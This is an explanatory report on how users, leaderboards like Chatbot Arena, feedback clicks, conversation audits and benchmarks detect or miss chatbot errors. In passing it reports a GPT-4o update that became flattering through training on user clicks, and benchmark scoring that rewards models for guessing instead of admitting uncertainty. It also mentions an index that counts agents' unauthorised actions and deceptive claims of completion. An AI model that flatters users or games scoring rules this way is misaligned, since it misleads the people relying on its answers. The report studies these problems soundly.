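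One of the experiments also compared a human-like, informal style with a machine-like one. Style had no significant effect on people's view of the dispute and little effect on their ratings of the model. In another experiment, researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply. These participants rated it more highly than those who thought an AI system had written it, but flattery swayed both groups equally. Asking people how much they trust a chatbot may therefore be a poor way to measure its influence on them.

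These experiments had no neutral reply for comparison. The 9% to 15% is the difference between endorsement and disapproval, so some of it may reflect a dislike of criticism. The disputes also had no factual answers, and the standard was the opinion of Reddit users, who could be wrong. The study gives good evidence that people rate replies higher when the replies agree with them, which could also distort the votes companies collect from users at scale. It gives only indirect evidence that flattery would make a false date or a wrong drug dose more believable.

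### Learning from experience

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on whether people learn how far to trust a chatbot by talking to it repeatedly. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions on subjects such as physics, probability and logic, then discussed five of them with an adviser. Depending on the experiment and the group, the adviser argued for the correct answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. Some participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, and others never did.

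Participants who saw the correct answers followed an AI adviser with a perfect record 67% of the time and one that had always been wrong 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the adviser that had always been right persuaded people 38% of the time and the one that had always been wrong 48%, and the paper treats the two as equally persuasive. People relied heavily on the adviser from the start, and their reliance fell only when they had evidence of its mistakes.

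Everyday use often resembles the version without feedback. Someone who asks a chatbot to translate a menu finds out at dinner whether the translation was right, but someone who asks why the Bronze Age ended may never find out whether the answer was correct. Long-time users may therefore learn a good deal about how well a chatbot translates menus but almost nothing about how accurate it is on history.

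The experiment was a hard test. The questions were deceptive enough that 90 students in a preliminary study got only 47% right, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers also instructed the models to argue for false answers, whereas a model that errs without such instructions might change its answer when a user objects. Still, the advisers used familiar methods, and flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion. In the one experiment that compared AI and human advisers, people followed the AI advisers 83% of the time and the human advisers 65% of the time.

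### Distrust of correct answers

In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, participants sometimes accepted the chatbot's wrong answers (over-reliance) and sometimes rejected its correct ones (under-reliance). When they considered a question hard for the chatbot, they were more likely to reject its answer, whether it was right or wrong. For someone who otherwise had a 50% chance of choosing correctly, rating the question one standard deviation harder for the chatbot corresponded to a 71% chance when the chatbot was wrong but only an 18% chance when it was right. Participants gave these ratings after answering, so some may have been justifying their choice. In written comments, 31 people said they distrusted chatbots by default and 19 said they trusted them.

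People's trust in a chatbot's answer also depends on the subject. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 people correct or incorrect chatbot answers about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Participants were sceptical of the medical answers, regardless of any signs of confidence or sources shown with them. Caution is sensible when a mistake could injure someone, but dismissing correct medical advice can also harm a patient.

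The earlier formula for a user's perceived error rate assumed that she never mistakes a correct answer for a wrong one. If she does so for a fraction f of correct answers, and e is the true error rate, then

perceived error rate = d × e + f × (1 − e)

Suppose a chatbot gets 5% of its answers wrong, and a user doubts 60% of the wrong answers and 30% of the correct ones. She will doubt 31.5% of all its answers (3% + 28.5%), so the chatbot will seem about six times as error-prone as it is. Fewer than one in ten of the answers she doubts will be wrong, and she will still believe 40% of its errors. The same person can therefore both over-rely and under-rely on a chatbot, and a perceived error rate can be too high or too low.

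### Knowledge, warnings and displayed confidence

Specialists should notice more of a chatbot's errors in their own field, because they can compare its answers with what they already know, and some results suggest this. Jones and colleagues found that true claims were more persuasive than false ones only when people were already very confident in their own answer. Yazan and colleagues found that people who knew more about AI terms such as "hallucination" did better when the chatbot was wrong, and not significantly worse when it was right.

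Non-specialists who feel knowledgeable about a subject do not seem to judge a chatbot's answers about it any better. Steyvers and colleagues divided readers of GPT-3.5's answers by how well they expected to do on each subject themselves. The calibration error was 28.9 points for the more confident group and 29.2 for the other. Yazan and colleagues found that people who felt familiar with a topic were more likely to accept a wrong answer about it. Neither study recruited specialists, so the results are little evidence of how a pharmacist would judge answers about medicines.

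A chatbot's wording could also show users when to be careful. Steyvers and colleagues estimated the effect of matching the wording to the model's internal confidence, so that a doubtful answer began "I am not sure". To do this, they kept only the ratings from the second experiment in which the two matched. Readers' calibration error fell from 26.4 to 15.0 points for GPT-3.5, from 29.1 to 22.5 for PaLM 2 and from 16.5 to 11.1 for GPT-4o mini. Discrimination rose to between 0.65 and 0.69.

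Those figures somewhat overstate the improvement, because the researchers chose the cut-offs between low, medium and high confidence that gave the best results on the same data. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, the calibration error for GPT-3.5 was 20.3 points, which is still an improvement. But the readers' own answers to the exam questions did not get better. They had learned when to doubt the model, but did not know enough to find the right answer themselves and could not look elsewhere, as they could have with a real chatbot.

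Confidence scores can also help, if they are informative. *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues, 2024) reports a preliminary study in which 181 people took a multiple-choice exam with help from Mistral 7B, a small model, and saw a confidence score beside each of its answers. People tended to follow informative scores and ignore random ones. The scores helped the weakest participants more than they raised average accuracy. Only about 20 people saw each version of the score, too few to estimate how much the scores helped.

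The much larger experiment by Warren and colleagues tested confidence labels, percentages, cautious wording and sources, and found only small effects. These cues changed how accurate an answer seemed at first, but the difference disappeared once people learned whether it was correct. This is unsurprising, because by then they no longer needed a confidence score. Interviews with eight AI users suggest one possible reason the initial effect was small, which is that people interpret confidence scores differently. Some took a percentage to be the chance that the answer was right, others took it to be the share of its content that was accurate, and one thought high confidence meant that the system had already checked its work.

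A warning may also reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance. Warren and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer made people less likely to accept errors but more likely to reject correct answers. Whether a warning helps overall depends on how often the chatbot is wrong and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

People can look things up instead of judging an answer by its wording, but this doesn't prevent every mistake. Yazan and colleagues describe an earlier trial in which people answered medical questions with or without AI help. Searching the web made those with AI help more accurate and less likely to agree blindly, but they still did worse overall than people who had no AI.

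### From planted errors to daily use

Half of the answers that Yazan and colleagues showed people were wrong, as were between 37% and 50% of those that Steyvers and colleagues showed. If a user doubts 60% of wrong answers and 30% of correct ones, two thirds of her doubts would be justified when half of all answers are wrong, but fewer than one in ten would be when only 5% are wrong. She may also stop looking for errors after 40 good answers in a row, which a short experiment with many errors would not reveal.

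The errors are also unusual. Yazan and colleagues had planned to use questions that chatbots had previously answered badly, but found that current models could answer most of them. So they wrote five of their six questions themselves, around details that are easy to overlook. One asked when a country first recognised internet access as a basic human right, and the answer depended on the difference between an Estonian law of 2000 and official recognition in France in 2009. People who miss that distinction might still notice an error about something familiar, such as their employer's address.

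Taking part in an experiment changes how people read. Steyvers and colleagues asked for a probability after each of 40 answers, which reminds readers that an answer may be wrong. People using a chatbot in daily life don't get these repeated reminders. But the people answering trivia questions were told not to look anything up, and they had nothing at stake. A tenant about to withhold rent on a chatbot's advice has more reason to check. These differences have opposite effects, so the detection rate in a laboratory could be higher or lower than in daily use.

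The participants in these experiments may be unusual. Jones and colleagues recruited psychology students for their first experiment. Most people who began the survey by Yazan and colleagues left after the introduction asked them to install a tracking extension. Those who stayed may be less wary of technology, and perhaps of chatbots, than most people.

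## User votes, ratings and conversation records

Pooling the reactions of millions of people covers far more conversations than any one user has, but it doesn't reveal the errors that users miss. If most people overlook the same kind of mistake, collecting more reactions only measures more precisely what people notice.

### How Chatbot Arena ranks models

The best-known pooled evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, a free website. Researchers at UC Berkeley opened it in 2023, and a company now runs it as Arena (formerly LMArena). *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) explains that a visitor types any prompt and receives answers from two unnamed models. The visitor can continue the conversation, then votes for one of the answers, a tie or "both are bad", and only afterwards learns which models wrote them. The founders asked for comparisons because they saw no way to make thousands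 of strangers apply the same marking scale.

Counting wins would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that gives each competitor a strength ξ and sets the probability of a win at

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(ξ_B − ξ_A))

A program finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. Arena then multiplies these strengths by about 174 and adds a constant, so that a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one.

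If A wins 640 of 1,000 votes against B, the odds are 640/360, or 1.78, so the difference in strength is ln 1.78 = 0.58, which is 100 points. If B wins 600 of 1,000 votes against C, its lead is ln 1.5 = 0.41, or 70 points. A therefore leads C by 170 points, even though no votes have compared them directly, and the formula predicts that A would win 73% of votes against C. If A wins only 60% when they are compared, no set of strengths fits all three results exactly, and the program finds the set that fits best.

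Models with neighbouring ranks can be nearly tied. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) describes a search for the votes that most affect the ranking. Removing two of 57,477 votes was enough to replace one version of GPT-4 with another at the top. Removing two votes at random would almost never change the leader, but a lead that depends on two votes is no reason to choose one model over the other. Arena now shows each model's rank alongside the range of ranks it could plausibly hold.

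### Why a preference gives no error rate

Adding the same number to every chatbot's strength leaves every predicted vote unchanged. The scale therefore has no fixed zero, so readers can't tell from a ranking whether the top chatbot is good or just less bad than the others.

Better voters wouldn't fix this. Imagine voters who always pick the correct answer when exactly one is correct and toss a coin otherwise. If the two models' error rates are e_A and e_B, and their errors are independent, then

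P(A wins) = (1 − e_A)e_B + ½[(1 − e_A)(1 − e_B) + e_A e_B] = ½ + (e_B − e_A)/2

Two models with error rates of 1% and 11% would split the votes 55 to 45, and so would two models with error rates of 40% and 50%. In both cases the leaderboard would show a lead of about 35 points.

When both answers are right, voters pick the one they like better rather than choosing at random. This preference matters more as models improve. If model A is wrong 3% of the time and model B 6%, exactly one answer is correct in fewer than 9% of their comparisons. If voters pick the correct answer in those and prefer B's style in 60% of the rest, B wins about 58% of all votes despite having twice the error rate.

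Voters also miss errors. Chiang and colleagues had graduate students re-judge a sample of contests between GPT-4-Turbo and one of two weaker models, spending three to five minutes on each and checking facts with a search engine. The public agreed with individual students 73% to 83% of the time, while the students agreed with each other 79% to 90%. The researchers attribute most of the gap to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors.

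Much of this agreement, which they consider good, could be due to chance. Against Llama-2-13B, the public preferred GPT-4-Turbo 81% of the time and one student preferred it 89% of the time. Ignoring ties, two people voting independently at those rates would agree about 75% of the time. The public and the student agreed 73% of the time. In the other three comparisons, agreement was between 5 and 12 points above chance. The public's votes clearly identified the stronger model overall, but a single vote was poor evidence about the answers being compared.

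The "both are bad" button comes closest to an absolute judgement, but it is an unreliable measure of failure rate because its use can rise even when the models stay the same. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 1.26 million votes on pairs of models that did not change between May 2023 and August 2024. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In 14 pairs that met often in both years, it rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. The stronger model's share of decisive votes showed no trend in 2024. The rise also appeared when the researchers followed the same voter over time, and it remained after they controlled for the language, difficulty and type of prompt.

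People may have come to expect more or become better at spotting faults. The released data contain no prompts or answers, so nobody can use them to tell which explanation is right. Either way, a monthly count of dissatisfied votes would have made these models appear to get worse when they had not changed. The result is also a reason to be cautious about complaints that a chatbot has "got dumber", though companies do sometimes change the model behind a product.

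### Correcting for style

In August 2024 Arena's researchers tried to separate what an answer says from how it looks. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added terms to the Bradley-Terry formula for differences in length and in the number of headings, bold phrases and lists. The length term is

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

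Answers of 500 and 520 tokens (short chunks of text) get a length difference of 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens get 0.33. The program estimates how much each feature sways voters together with the models' strengths. Length had by far the largest effect of the four features. With this correction, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose considerably. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, describes a later version that also adjusts for emojis and emotional tone.

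The correction can be too strong or too weak. A longer answer may be longer because it explains a step that the other leaves out, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't tell useful length from padding. The correction also doesn't help voters mark down errors they don't recognize. *Style Over Substance* (2025) reports experiments in which evaluators rated answers containing factual errors above answers that were too short or ungrammatical. Asking for a separate score on each quality improved the verdicts of judge models, particularly on accuracy, but did not significantly improve those of crowd workers.

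### The dispute over private testing

A ranking depends on which models companies enter, and some companies could test more versions than others before choosing one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) combined data on two million contests and found that Arena let companies test several unreleased versions of a model and publish only the one they chose. By their count, Meta tested 27 private versions between January and March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google tested 10 in the same period.

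Choosing the best of several scores inflates the result even when the versions are identical, because each score is partly luck. If each score has a standard error of 10 points, the highest of ten identical entries will on average be about 15 points above the true score, and the highest of 27 about 20 points above. Singh and colleagues tested this on a small scale with two copies of the same model, which scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models in between.

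In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena replied that the two confidence intervals overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. That was correct, but a company that may keep the higher of two scores benefits from that noise. LMArena had a better case on the size of the effect. The gain in Singh and colleagues' simulation depended on how widely they assumed scores to vary, and their paper reports it inconsistently, as about 50 points from 20 versions in one place and about 100 points from 10 in another. LMArena calculated a gain of around 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and was right that the gain shrinks towards zero as new votes come in after release.

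They don't remove real differences between versions. When Singh and colleagues entered two different candidates for the same release, they scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between, though the intervals overlapped slightly. LMArena regards picking the stronger candidate as a proper use of its service, and it is for someone who wants answers that people enjoy. It is less reassuring about reliability, because the company has selected the version that pleases voters, who overlook factual errors.

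The same concern applies to training. Companies receive the prompts that visitors send to their models, and Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a set of prompts drawn from the site, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, while its performance on other tasks improved little. LMArena pointed out that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses a judge model instead of voters, so the result doesn't show that a company could double its win rate on the live site. It is still reasonable evidence that a model can learn the tastes and habits of Arena's visitors without becoming much better at other tasks.

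Part of the dispute was over which models count as open. LMArena objected that the critics had put open models' share of the activity at only 8.8% when the true share was 40.9%. The current version of the paper gives fully open-source models 8.9% and models with downloadable weights another 29.7%, which together is close to LMArena's figure. Both sides had a stake in the dispute, since several of the critics worked at Cohere, which had models in the ranking, and LMArena was defending its own product.

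### Arena in 2026

Arena has adopted some of the proposed reforms. Under the policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a model tested before release carries a preliminary score until enough new votes arrive, and Arena publicly lists the models retired from the contests. If Arena publishes a score before the model is generally available, the company must confirm in writing that the public will get the same model. Arena still lets companies test several private versions and shares conversations with those companies. It publishes only a fraction of its data, so outsiders can check the calculation on that fraction but can't recompute the whole ranking.

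The site has also become much larger. Arena (2026) reports more than 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes. Its income comes from businesses that pay for detailed results, including the AI companies whose models it ranks. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business*, put this income at an annual rate of $100 million in June. Being paid by companies it ranks makes Arena's unpublished data more important, though it doesn't prove favouritism.

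New sources of votes bring new biases. In May 2026 Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats on its site that it had turned into contests partway through. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, these voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena now adjusts for both effects. The data company Scale AI corrects its rival ranking for loading time as well as length and formatting, according to its *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025).

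Since June 2026 Arena has also ranked agents by what happens during their work, including downloads, retries and expressions of disapproval. These signals need as much care in interpreting as votes do. Until September, Arena's "steerability" score measured how often a model fixed a mistake after the user corrected it, so a model that made more mistakes had more chances to earn credit, and one that was right the first time earned none. Arena then changed the score to count every turn it could judge. Its Alignment Index, launched in October, measures unauthorised actions, false attribution and deceptive claims of completion. The index is closer to a count of failures than user preferences are, but it covers agents rather than everyday questions.

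### Thumbs-up and the GPT-4o update

Most chatbots have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beside each answer. These ratings come from real use, and users rate each answer on its own rather than against another, so the ratings avoid two weaknesses of Arena votes. But clicking is optional, and people click for many reasons. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, 50 of them wrong. Users notice ten of the errors and click thumbs-down on three. They also click thumbs-down on ten correct answers because the reply was slow or they disliked what it said. The company receives 13 complaints, only three of them about errors, and none about the other 47 errors.

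On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it conspicuously flattering. It began to withdraw the update three days later. The following month, OpenAI explained in a post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, that it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It still considered the clicks useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But it believed that this reward and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check, and that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. This fits the experiments in which people rated flattering replies more highly.

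OpenAI didn't isolate the effect of the clicks, so it's unclear how much of the flattery they caused. But the episode shows that ratings can fail as a safety check. Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and a trial with a small number of users suggested that they liked the new version. Some expert testers had warned, correctly, that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the test and trial results and released it.

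### Failures without complaints

Researchers who have whole conversations can look for failures directly instead of waiting for users to report them. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, did this with 100,000 English-language conversations from WildChat, a public collection of about a million exchanges with ChatGPT from April 2023 to May 2024. They left out immediate refusals, sexually explicit material and attempts to trick the model. Claude Opus 4.6, acting as the judge model, labelled 62,557 of the conversations (63%) as containing a failure:

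| Type of failure | Conversations | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Invisible: the user gave no sign of a problem | 49,368 | 79% |
| Visible: the user corrected, complained or repeated the request | 7,632 | 12% |
| Mixed: the user reacted to some problems but not others | 5,557 | 9% |

Potts and Sudhof conclude that monitoring that relies on complaints would catch only 12% of failures. It would actually flag 21% of the failed conversations, because the mixed ones also contain complaints. By this count, users still showed no dissatisfaction in about four out of five failed conversations.

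Users who don't object to an error in a conversation record may still have noticed it. Erdal (2025), in *I thought having a robot would make my life easier mister*, studied 24 WildChat conversations in which users responded to obvious errors, and found that some users recognised a false answer but withheld the correction. Others tested the chatbot with questions they could already answer. Users who see that a reply is useless may also close the window without commenting.

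Conversation length matters even more. In 63% of the conversations that Potts and Sudhof sampled, the user sent one message and left. These users had no opportunity to object, so any failure is invisible by definition. In longer conversations, 50% of failures were invisible. Single-message conversations seem to account for most of the invisible failures, although Potts and Sudhof deny this. If all 13,189 visible and mixed failures they counted were in longer conversations and made up half the failures there, the longer conversations contained about 13,000 invisible failures. The other 36,000 or so, nearly three quarters of all invisible failures, were in single-message conversations. The 50% figure is therefore the better estimate of how often users who keep talking don't object to a failure.

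### How models marked the conversations

First, three models, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, tagged each conversation turn by turn for 63 possible signals, such as a factual error, a missed intention or a frustrated user. The judge then determined from a short report of those tags, without the conversation itself, whether there had been a failure and of which type. Potts and Sudhof adopted this two-stage method after Opus and GPT-5.4 agreed with each other more when using it on 10,000 conversations than when reading the conversations directly.

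They measured agreement partly with Cohen's kappa, which allows for matches that would happen by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. For the failure labels, kappa was 0.84 with the two-stage method and 0.62 with direct reading, while raw agreement was 94% and 86%. The raw figures average four yes-or-no comparisons, one for each label ("none", "visible", "invisible" and "mixed"), so if one model answers "invisible" and the other "none", they still match on the other two. Counting only identical labels, the two models agreed on about 88% of conversations with the two-stage method and about 72% with direct reading.

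Some of the improvement comes from the method itself, because in the second stage both models work from the same report and will tend to reach the same verdict even if the report is wrong. They agreed less on the underlying tags, with a kappa of 0.49 for factual errors and 0.47 for whether the answer addressed the user's intention. Agreement between the two models also doesn't show that their labels are accurate. The researchers read samples of conversations while developing the categories, but they don't report how often the final labels matched those of human markers.

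### What the failure label covers

The instructions to the judge defined an invisible failure as output that was "wrong, off-target, or inadequate" in ways the user didn't flag. That definition covers a false date, a correct answer to a slightly different question, and a competent but thin essay. The most common pattern was the "walkaway", in which the conversation stops with the user's need apparently unmet. A satisfied user who copies the answer and leaves produces much the same record, so the judge has to guess whether the need was met. The second most common was the "silent mismatch", an answer to a question the user didn't quite ask. Only the third, the "confidence trap", in which the user accepts a wrong answer stated with certainty, corresponds closely to an unnoticed factual error.

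Several of the tags concern how the model answered as much as what it said. One marks answers given without first asking a clarifying question, and the labelling models applied it to 39.5% of ChatGPT's answers in a subsample of 2,000. Opus and GPT-5.4 agreed on this tag only slightly more often than chance would predict (κ = 0.21). People who ask for a birthday poem, for example, often want the poem and not a question about the recipient. The 63% is therefore best read as the share of conversations in which a demanding reader might have wanted something better, not the share containing a false statement.

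Both researchers are at Bigspin AI, which stands to benefit if developers decide they need this kind of monitoring. The paper recommends its own categories for such monitoring. The researchers have released their code and labels, so anyone can have people re-mark a few hundred randomly chosen conversations, which would be more useful than further agreement between models.

### The rerun with newer models

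WildChat's answers came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so Potts and Sudhof sent the prompts from 2,000 single-message conversations to Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and the older GPT-4.1. The judge found failures in 41.7% of the original answers and in less than 10% of the newer ones.

A fall that large is unlikely to be an artefact, but its exact size is doubtful. One reason the researchers give for trusting the judge is that it was far more capable than the models that wrote the original answers. It had no such advantage over the new answers, some of which it wrote itself, and a judge tends to miss mistakes that it would also make. The baseline is also puzzling, because if 41.7% were the typical failure rate for single-message conversations, about 98% of the longer ones would have had to fail for the overall rate to reach 63%.

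The rerun also used the API with a one-line instruction, so it tested models rather than chatbots. Potts and Sudhof report that most of the remaining failures were still invisible, but this was almost inevitable because the people who wrote the prompts in 2023 and 2024 never saw the new answers. The rerun provides evidence of how much models have improved, but not of whether today's users notice more of the failures.

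A chatbot's answers can become more tiresome to read even when it makes fewer mistakes. The models tagged 27.9% of Sonnet's answers as giving more than the user wanted, compared with 17.2% of the original answers.

### Records that outsiders cannot see

A company's records of one chatbot's conversations in a given month come close to an ideal population to sample from. They contain the questions people asked, in their real wording and proportions, and the answers the whole product gave, with its hidden instructions, memory and search. A researcher could have experts mark a random sample of 2,000 conversations and estimate the product's error rate for that month to within about one percentage point.

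Companies have good reasons not to share these records. People tell chatbots about illnesses, debts and affairs, often naming relatives who haven't consented, and deleting names may not hide who is speaking. Public collections avoid the problem by asking permission, but this changes who takes part. WildChat offered free access to ChatGPT in exchange for permission to publish conversations without identifying details. That would attract people who wanted a free service and deter anyone asking about a confidential contract. Arena's visitors agree to publication when they accept its terms of use, and Chiang and colleagues expected them to be mostly hobbyists and researchers trying out models.

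WildChat's conversations are also more than two years old. Potts and Sudhof cite figures showing that ChatGPT was handling 2.6 billion messages a day by June 2025, nearly six times as many as a year earlier, so its users and their questions have probably changed since the WildChat conversations took place.

Developers can measure errors on their own traffic, and OpenAI did so in the system card (a safety and performance report) for GPT-5 in August 2025. It took prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, let the models search the web, and had a judge model with web access look for factual errors:

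| Model | Claims with an error | Answers with at least one major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% |
| GPT-5 main | 9.6% | 11.6% |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% |
| GPT-5 thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% |

Newer models have replaced all four, so these error rates are not current. The design still suits the question better than votes or clicks do, because it starts from realistic use and counts errors that users may have missed. It also specifies its units. The two figures for GPT-5 thinking are almost equal only because the first column includes minor errors, which the second leaves out.

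The marking is the weak point, because people who independently checked claims the judge had assessed agreed with it on 75% of them. OpenAI reviewed the disagreements and concluded that the judge tended to find more genuine errors than the people did. That may be right, but when the measured error rates are 5% to 13%, disagreement on a quarter of claims means the true rates could be quite different, unless the checked claims were unusually difficult. Methods exist to correct for a judge model's mistakes, but they require reliable human marks.

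Outsiders can check the arithmetic and wording of such a report. They can also ask the product their own questions and see whether the new model makes fewer mistakes than the old one. They can't see which prompts OpenAI chose, how it decided the prompts were representative, or which claims the judge marked wrong. A company could have these checked without publishing anyone's conversations by letting an independent team use the company's computers to draw the sample and mark the answers, then release only the counts.

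## Benchmarks of questions with known answers

Outsiders who can't see a company's records can still write questions, work out the correct answers in advance, and ask every model the same questions. Such a benchmark doesn't depend on users noticing errors, because the tester already knows the right answers. The comparison is fair only if every model also goes through the same procedure.

### What a standard procedure fixes

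In January 2026 NIST released AI 800-2, draft voluntary guidance on choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST invited comments until 31 March in the accompanying announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, but had apparently not issued a final version by early December. It acknowledges that automated benchmarks can't serve every purpose.

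*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of specialist knowledge built at the testing firm Artificial Analysis. By contrast, *Humanity's First Exam*, which Kelly and colleagues at Google released in November 2026, consists of tasks that most people find easy.

| What the procedure fixes | AA-Omniscience | Humanity's First Exam |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 6,000 specialist factual questions | 544 simple tasks, 316 of them with an image |
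| Prompt | The question, with an instruction to answer only if confident | The question alone |
| Settings | Reasoning level, shown beside each score | Reasoning level, shown beside each score |
| Attempts | One | Six |
| Tools | None | None |
| Marking | A judge model: correct, partly correct, incorrect or not answered | A judge model: correct or not |
| Main figure | Correct answers minus incorrect ones, per 100 questions | Share of task families with every try correct |

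A change in any row can change the score. On Humanity's First Exam, Gemini 3.6 Flash got 55% of its answers right at its lowest reasoning setting and 84% at a high one, so a score reported with only the model's name is hard to interpret. AA-Omniscience tests what a model remembers, but with web search it would test how well the model looks things up. One AA-Omniscience question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. Under the marking rule, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partly correct, and "28.0" is incorrect. A tester who accepted rounded figures as correct would report a higher accuracy for the same answers.

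A report of a benchmark score should also give the number of questions and the uncertainty in the score. GPQA-Diamond, a science benchmark, has only 198 questions, so a score of 95% has a margin of error of about three percentage points. NIST analysed 22 language models' results on this and two other benchmarks, using statistical models that account for differences in question difficulty. In many cases, these statistical models estimated the uncertainty more precisely than the usual methods.

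A standard procedure makes a score repeatable, but the score may still measure the wrong thing. The International Network, or NAAIMES (2026), does not cover how to interpret results in its guidance on automated tests. In a comment on NIST's draft, Princeton researchers argued that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient, and that evaluators should treat reliability as an objective from the start.

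### Why plain accuracy rewards guessing

Most benchmarks report accuracy, the share of all questions that a model answers correctly. A wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this rule encourages models to make things up. A guess with probability p of being right scores p points on average, so a model raises its expected score by guessing even when it is almost certainly wrong.

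A leaderboard based on accuracy can rank a model above another that gives fewer false answers. For example, two models might each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly without guessing. If the first responds "I don't know" to the other 40, its accuracy is 60% and it gives no false answers. If the second guesses on those 40 and gets one in ten right, its accuracy rises to 64%, but it gives 36 false answers.

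A benchmark that scores only accuracy can rank a model that guesses above one that abstains when unsure. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini got more than three quarters of the questions wrong, while GPT-5-mini often abstained and made far fewer errors. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that only one, WildBench, gave any credit for admitting uncertainty.

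Companies use benchmark scores to choose between versions of a model, so a bad scoring rule could affect the products people use. The argument proves that an incentive to guess exists, but not how much of a chatbot's guessing it causes. Companies also have reasons to discourage false answers, such as customer complaints. Models would make some errors even without the incentive, because they cannot infer facts such as a stranger's birthday from patterns in their training data.

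### Charging for wrong answers

Many human exams deduct marks for wrong answers, and the same can be done for models. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs L points. A model with a probability p of being right can expect

p − (1 − p) × L

points from answering. This is above zero only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). A tester who wants answers only above a confidence of t therefore sets L/(1 + L) equal to t, which gives

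L = t/(1 − t)

For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. The expected score for answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points at 80% confidence and 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points at 70%, so a model should answer in the first case and abstain in the second. At exactly 75%, answering and abstaining have the same expected score. (The 2025 paper mistakenly gives the penalty for 75% as 2, which would make answering worthwhile at any confidence above 67%.) With a penalty of 3, the cautious model in the earlier example still scores 60, while the guesser falls from 64 to 64 − 3 × 36 = −44.

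The right threshold depends on the question. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) published a revised version of the paper in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the weight limit of a lift. No single penalty suits both, so they propose stating the scoring rule in the prompt. A model can then guess when a wrong answer loses no points and answer more cautiously when it loses 9.

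They tested this on SimpleQA with four models and a simple way of reducing errors. Each model answered a question twice, compared its two answers, and abstained if they disagreed:

| Model | Accuracy, no check | Accuracy, with check | Score with a stated penalty of 1, no check | Score with a stated penalty of 1, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 61 | 46 | 55 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 42 | 18 | 30 |
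| Grok 4 | 49 | 36 | 22 | 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 34 | 14 | 17 |

The check lowered every model's accuracy but raised every model's score when a one-point penalty applied. Most of this reversal comes from the penalty itself rather than its announcement, because the check also raised all four scores when the researchers deducted the point without telling the model. Announcing the penalty also helped without the check, raising GPT-5's score from 5 to 18 and Grok 4's from 2 to 22, so the models did adjust to the rule.

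The four models didn't adjust enough to the stated penalties. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero without the check, so a program that always replied "I don't know" would have beaten them. Newer models may do better. A harder limitation, which Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, is that people rarely tell a chatbot how sure it should be before answering. Someone who asks whether two medicines are safe together expects the chatbot to judge that from the question, and a test with stated penalties doesn't measure whether it can.

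### AA-Omniscience

AA-Omniscience uses a penalty of one point, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 50%. The questions cover 42 topics in business, health, law, software, science and the humanities. A program wrote them from textbooks, official documents and similar sources, then removed or rewrote the vague ones. "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?", for example, became a question about a Privy Council case decided in 2020. The index is

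100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

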